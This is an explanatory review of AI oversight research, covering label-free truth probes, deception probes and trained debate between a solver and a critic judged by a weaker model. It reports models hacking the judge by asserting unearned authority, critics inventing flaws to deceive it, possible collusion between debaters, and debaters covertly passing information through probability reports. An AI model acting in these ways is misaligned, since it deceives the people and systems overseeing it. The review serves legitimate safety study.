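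These prompts were artificial, so the team also tried more natural wording. They added an instruction to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to read each question literally and avoid myths. One version gave the instruction directly, and the other said that a "Professor Smith" had received it. Both improved accuracy on Chinchilla, especially for PCA and k-means, but the differences were less systematic on the other models. Farquhar and colleagues argued that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge, and that a researcher without labels would have no principled way to choose the prompt.

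Finally, they compared the answers of CCS and PCA. PCA does not use consistency, yet in every case tested the two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would have. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, later found a likely reason by training probes with one term of the CCS loss at a time. On five datasets where CCS works well, the confidence term alone gave average accuracies of 81% to 100%, while the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. The confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, as PCA does.

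### Few truth-like features or many?

Burns had anticipated in 2022 that CCS might find something other than the model's own beliefs, such as what a human would say. He expected a model to represent few enough "truth-like" features that researchers could list them all and identify the right one. For example, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50% on questions no human can answer, while a feature for the model's own belief could be near 0% or 100%.

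Farquhar and colleagues doubted that only a few features in a model would pass a consistency test. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so a stricter test wouldn't necessarily distinguish them from the model's beliefs. This is plausible, but neither side had counted the features in a real model.

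The Alice experiments support this argument less than they first seem to. Kenton and his co-authors pointed out that a probe could predict Alice's stated opinion without representing her beliefs, by checking whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched. Such a probe would still fail to find the review's sentiment, but it wouldn't show that CCS finds the beliefs of simulated characters. The experiment with Alice's implied opinion avoids this problem because the prompt doesn't state her answer to the new question. However, Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce its result on three other models.

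Laurito and colleagues also proposed a fix, which averages the two activations in each pair, groups similar averages into clusters, and normalises each cluster separately. Every pair contains one true and one false text, so averaging should cancel out the truth feature and leave the features that both texts share, such as "Banana". On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random words and from 56% to 77% with Alice's stated opinion. PCA improved from 51% to 81% with the random words but hardly at all with the opinion. The original problem was milder than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, since few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's opinion.

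The clustering repair did not change the effect of prompt wording. With or without it, PCA scored 66% with the plain prompt and 79% with either of the more careful ones. A supervised probe scored 81% with all three, so the information was still in the activations under the plain prompt, but the label-free method was failing to find it.

### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Schouten and Bloem rewrote CCS as an equation with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on the random seed. Their method also ranks several candidate directions, which shows researchers when the data contain more than one strong contrast. In COPA, a dataset about the plausible causes and effects of everyday events, the top direction separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones, and the second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. The ranking helps researchers diagnose a failure, but they still have to work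 out what each direction means.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and found no reliable label-free method. With Llama 3.1, adding a character's agreement to one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, while adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five. On statements by politicians and other public statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt was about factual correctness. The methods were also overconfident about political opinions that have no correct answer. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that one method came to classify all the politically liberal answers as correct.

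Supervised probes do better when the test resembles their training. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites scores of 0.96 to 0.999 for deception probes published in 2025, but also later tests in which probes scored about 0.37.

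Jayabahu showed that a probe's training data can push its score below 0.5, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has hidden or lost the truth. He rewarded a model, Gemma-2-9B, for telling an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and telling a rival the opposite. In conversations with the ally, the true bit and the answer the task called for were always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations couldn't distinguish them. On conversations with the rival, it scored 0.006, ranking almost every case backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may simply have read a copy that the model retained.

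Role-play can also mislead probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model consistently said as an ordinary assistant. Many of the eight existing probes they tested missed these lies, particularly when true and false answers both followed the character's instructions.

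They then built three tests in which truth conflicted with something a probe might mistake for it. In one, the instructions were to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to judge a correct answer in round brackets against a wrong one in square brackets. Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. A new probe passed all three after being trained on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with the instructions.

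Both remedies need labelled examples, which people can supply for sums and well-known facts but not for questions beyond their knowledge. One compromise is to train a probe on easy questions and hope it also works on hard ones. Canavan and colleagues tried this by training a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers and using it to detect malicious computer commands. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. They could measure the difference because they had the correct labels. They warned that without labels, a method's failure might go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

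## Can a weaker judge train a stronger model through debate?

When developers don't have labelled answers, they need a way other than probes to check a strong model. Kenton's main experiments since 2024 concern scalable oversight, in which strong models help a weaker supervisor judge them. Debate is the method he has studied most.

### The original proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to play a debate game. Two agents see a question, answer it and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent does best by telling the truth, and training it to win also trains it to be honest.

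Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The judge can't count them, so Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the range until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect players, a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They called this only an analogy, and left the question of whether lying is harder with real judges and questions to experiments.

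Kenton's 2021 paper on language agents raised a concern about debate. Debaters are rewarded for convincing the judge, so they may learn to deceive if deception helps them do so.

Early results with people were mixed. Julian Michael and others, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), noted that earlier debates of one or two turns had not significantly helped judges answer questions about a long text. Their own debates helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 debated instead.

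### Debate without training

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models in place of human debaters and judges. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and gave every question two possible answers. In debate, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, one copy argued for a single answer and the judge could question it. The team ran each consultancy twice, with the consultant defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once.

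Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed it would score 50%. A judge that answers alone is a stronger baseline. On three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read and quote from a source text, but the judge saw only the quotations. On five others, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

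| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, source text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The ninth task, which included images, showed no significant difference for the one judge that could see them. Judges did better when they could read the hidden text themselves than with any debate about it, so much of debate's benefit on those tasks came from giving the judge information it lacked. Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters, so the results for the two judges between them in strength are the most informative about oversight.

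In a second comparison, the model chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 84% of the questions without hidden information or images. When it argued unopposed, as an open consultant, judges accepted its answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes. In open debate, where an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

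The team also rated the persuasiveness of five debaters by how often they beat one another. All five won more easily when assigned the correct answer. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but the effect was small and appeared mainly where the judge couldn't see the source text. Extra rounds made no significant difference. As a rough substitute for training, the team let each debater choose its most persuasive argument from four attempts. This made no significant difference either, which the team counted as a mildly bad sign.

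They stayed hopeful for two reasons. The 2018 proposal was about training models through debate, and nobody had trained these debaters that way. Developers had also tuned the judges mainly to answer questions, so the judges may have had little training in assessing debates. All these models are now old, and researchers have since run the training experiment.

### Training the debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that judges were about four percentage points more accurate after models had trained to win debates. Their debaters defended assigned answers to reading questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues asked whether debate would improve the model's own answers. Kenton was one of four joint first authors.

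RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which a model's judgments provide the reward. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation questions by itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25, so each could gain only at the other's expense. A third run rewarded the solver for matching the true answer, to show roughly how well the model could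 do with perfect supervision. The other runs used true answers only to measure progress.

The team measured reward hacking by the judge's performance, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP counts right answers the judge accepts, TN wrong answers it rejects, FP wrong answers it accepts, and FN right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge that accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.63. If the solver learns to be more convincing without being right more often, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions, and with it the reward, rises from 75% to 96%, while the MCC falls to 0.20.

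The baseline followed this pattern. Its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and its accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver learned to assert answers with unearned authority and to write as though it were another participant in the exchange, which it did almost every time by 60% of the way through training. The solver did not develop these habits when a critic was present. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

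Peak accuracy on validation questions was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the run with true answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the weak judge's verdicts and training on the truth.

How long the accuracy lasted matters more than the two-point gain. The baseline's reward keeps rising after its accuracy peaks, so a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training. A developer with an answer key could stop at the peak and lose little, but wouldn't need a judge. If a method holds its accuracy, the developer doesn't have to guess when to stop.

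The evidence for the gain is also weaker than it appears. It comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs with differing word limits or prompts, and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but called such figures overconfident because the calculation treated repeated attempts at the same question as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly may also take longer to learn to fool the judge, so the critic may not be the only cause of the delay.

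Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Another experiment suggests why hacking is hard to avoid. When the team trained on only a fifth of the questions, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new questions better than skill at mathematics did. The team suggested that this happened because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics.

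### Weaker judges and players told to mislead

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. In the baseline, the solver quickly learned to hack this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in performance, and letting the solver rebut the critic slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the solver trained by the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained by the normal judge with only a critic. The rebuttal had not helped with the normal judge, where the critic alone already maintained performance.

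In another experiment, the team prompted the solver to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but the solver learned during training to ignore the instruction and reached about its usual peak. The same happened in the baseline, although the judge's performance later declined there, as before. With the weakened judge, the team also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The solver still reached roughly its usual peak, but the critic kept inventing flaws and the judge kept believing them. The team called prompted misalignment a "relatively mild stress test". A model that had learned a hidden goal in earlier training might not drop it so easily.

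Rewards also overrode good instructions. The standard prompt told the critic to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic prompted to find the strongest evidence against the solver.

### A critic that may lie

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The team therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think a critic that hacks the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless designers restrict the players. The drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

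Even within the limit, the critic mixed real objections with quibbles and bluster. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argued that this is tolerable up to a point, because developers would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the critic. The critic's job, like a defence lawyer's, is to make the best case whatever the facts. They accepted that it may lie, as long as the solver's answers end up correct and aligned. This gives up part of what Irving and colleagues hoped for in 2018, when they expected both debaters to tell the truth. It also confirms the reservation from 2021, because a critic that wins reward by inventing a flaw deceives the judge under Kenton's definition. Brown-Cohen and Kenton weren't content with the critic's behaviour either, and named hacking in the later turns as one of the main problems to fix.

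Part of the difficulty may be that the judge is hard to persuade of the truth. In a separate test, the team rewarded the critic for correctly classifying a fixed model's solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could evidently tell good solutions from bad, so the obstacle was persuading the judge, whose verdicts may have been too hard to change or too erratic for the critic to learn from.

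### Rival results

Kenton and colleagues compared their work with a concurrent project by Wells and others, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. That solver also became more accurate, but hacking got worse as the critic learned to win with harsh and baseless criticism. Kenton's team pointed out that the other project's model could already solve most of its easier questions, and thought this had led Wells and others to handicap it by cutting its reasoning short. A critic has little to gain from honest criticism when there are few real errors left to find. The word limits may matter as much as the difficulty of the questions, since Kenton's own critic came to dominate the game without them.

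In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and others at Arcadia Alignment used selection to imitate training. For each of 28 questions in coding, formal proof and visual puzzles, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate and, in coding and proof, countered the judge hacking they saw without one. Selecting stronger critiques had no measurable further benefit. Kenton's team found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than the baseline.

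The difference in methods may explain the disagreement. Selection can only pick from answers a model already gives, one question at a time. Reinforcement learning can discover a trick that works on every question. If that trick beats a fixed critic, a critic that adapts becomes useful. Arcadia Alignment acknowledged that its method can't detect such tricks. It also tested so few questions that it could have missed a small benefit from better critics.

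In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how well a judge labels answers as right or wrong, without training any model. Their critic could agree with the solver. Debate clearly beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. The gain was about 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and judges tended to summarise the critic's view without testing it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they later added a mathematics task and described the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

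Rebuttals added nothing in that study, which fits Kenton's result with the normal judge but not with the weakened one. The weakened judge was also Flash Lite, but it had less room to think and faced a solver and critic that were learning to exploit it. Rebuttals may help little until critics learn to mislead the judge. Together with Gemma 7B's failure in 2024, the results suggest that debate helps most when a judge can't answer the question alone but can check a specific claim about it.

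### Harder tasks, stronger debaters and the theory

Developers most need oversight for "fuzzy" tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research or judging whether code is easy to maintain. A judge can check a disputed step in mathematics, but a plausible argument about research strategy may have no step that can be checked as firmly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggested training with small models on such tasks and using a more powerful judge to measure the outcome. This would make experiments possible, but it would leave open what to do when the model in training is the most powerful one available.

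Kenton's experiments also haven't used human judges. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to judge the next generation, because people can't read attempts that run to millions of tokens. They expect people to design the rules and audit the results. On that view, a weaker Gemini judging a stronger one is a fair model of future oversight. But the two models share much of their design and training, and a judge facing a far more capable debater might fail in ways these experiments can't reveal. Already misaligned debaters could also collude to fool the judge.

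In theory, a much stronger debater might also make an argument with a flaw that its opponent can't find in a reasonable time, which would make lying easier than refuting. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which Brown-Cohen co-wrote, offers a protocol that avoids this problem for some arguments. One debater, Alice, supports her claim with sub-claims and states which are true. The other, Bob, picks one at random, using weights he can calculate without knowing where the error is, and the debate continues on that sub-claim until it reaches something a human can judge.

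Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 published papers support an assumption by claiming that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. If she had claimed only 50, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. The rules make Alice lose if her argument is that fragile. With three levels of such sub-claims, one debate has at least a 1/4³, or 1/64, chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate about 290 times would catch it 99% of the time, whereas checking everything would mean judging 99³, or roughly 970,000, claims.

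Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and that no protocol whose only human input is verdicts can do substantially better. The proof assumes that the human's verdicts are correct and that Alice can find a robust enough argument for a true claim. Many good arguments, including long mathematical proofs, are not robust because they fail if one step is wrong.

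The proof also does not show that training will find the honest strategy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier theory for mostly ignoring this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, the debaters must learn from the verdicts how the judge decides. They constructed cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers but cooperating ones do after a fixed number of mistakes. In other cases, each mistaken verdict can cause many mistakes by the learner, so a judge that is rarely wrong may still train a model that is often wrong. These are worst cases, however, and Kenton's solver did improve with a fallible judge.

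Even when verdicts are correct, a debater can still influence the judge in unintended ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed a protocol in which a debater reports a series of probabilities and loses only if one is clearly off. The debater can shift each probability slightly, still win, and over many rounds convey a substantial amount of information about something the judge never asked about. Holland and colleagues reduced this effect by having the opponent check for errors that persist across several rounds, but this gives the judge more work and doesn't rule out other ways of influencing it.
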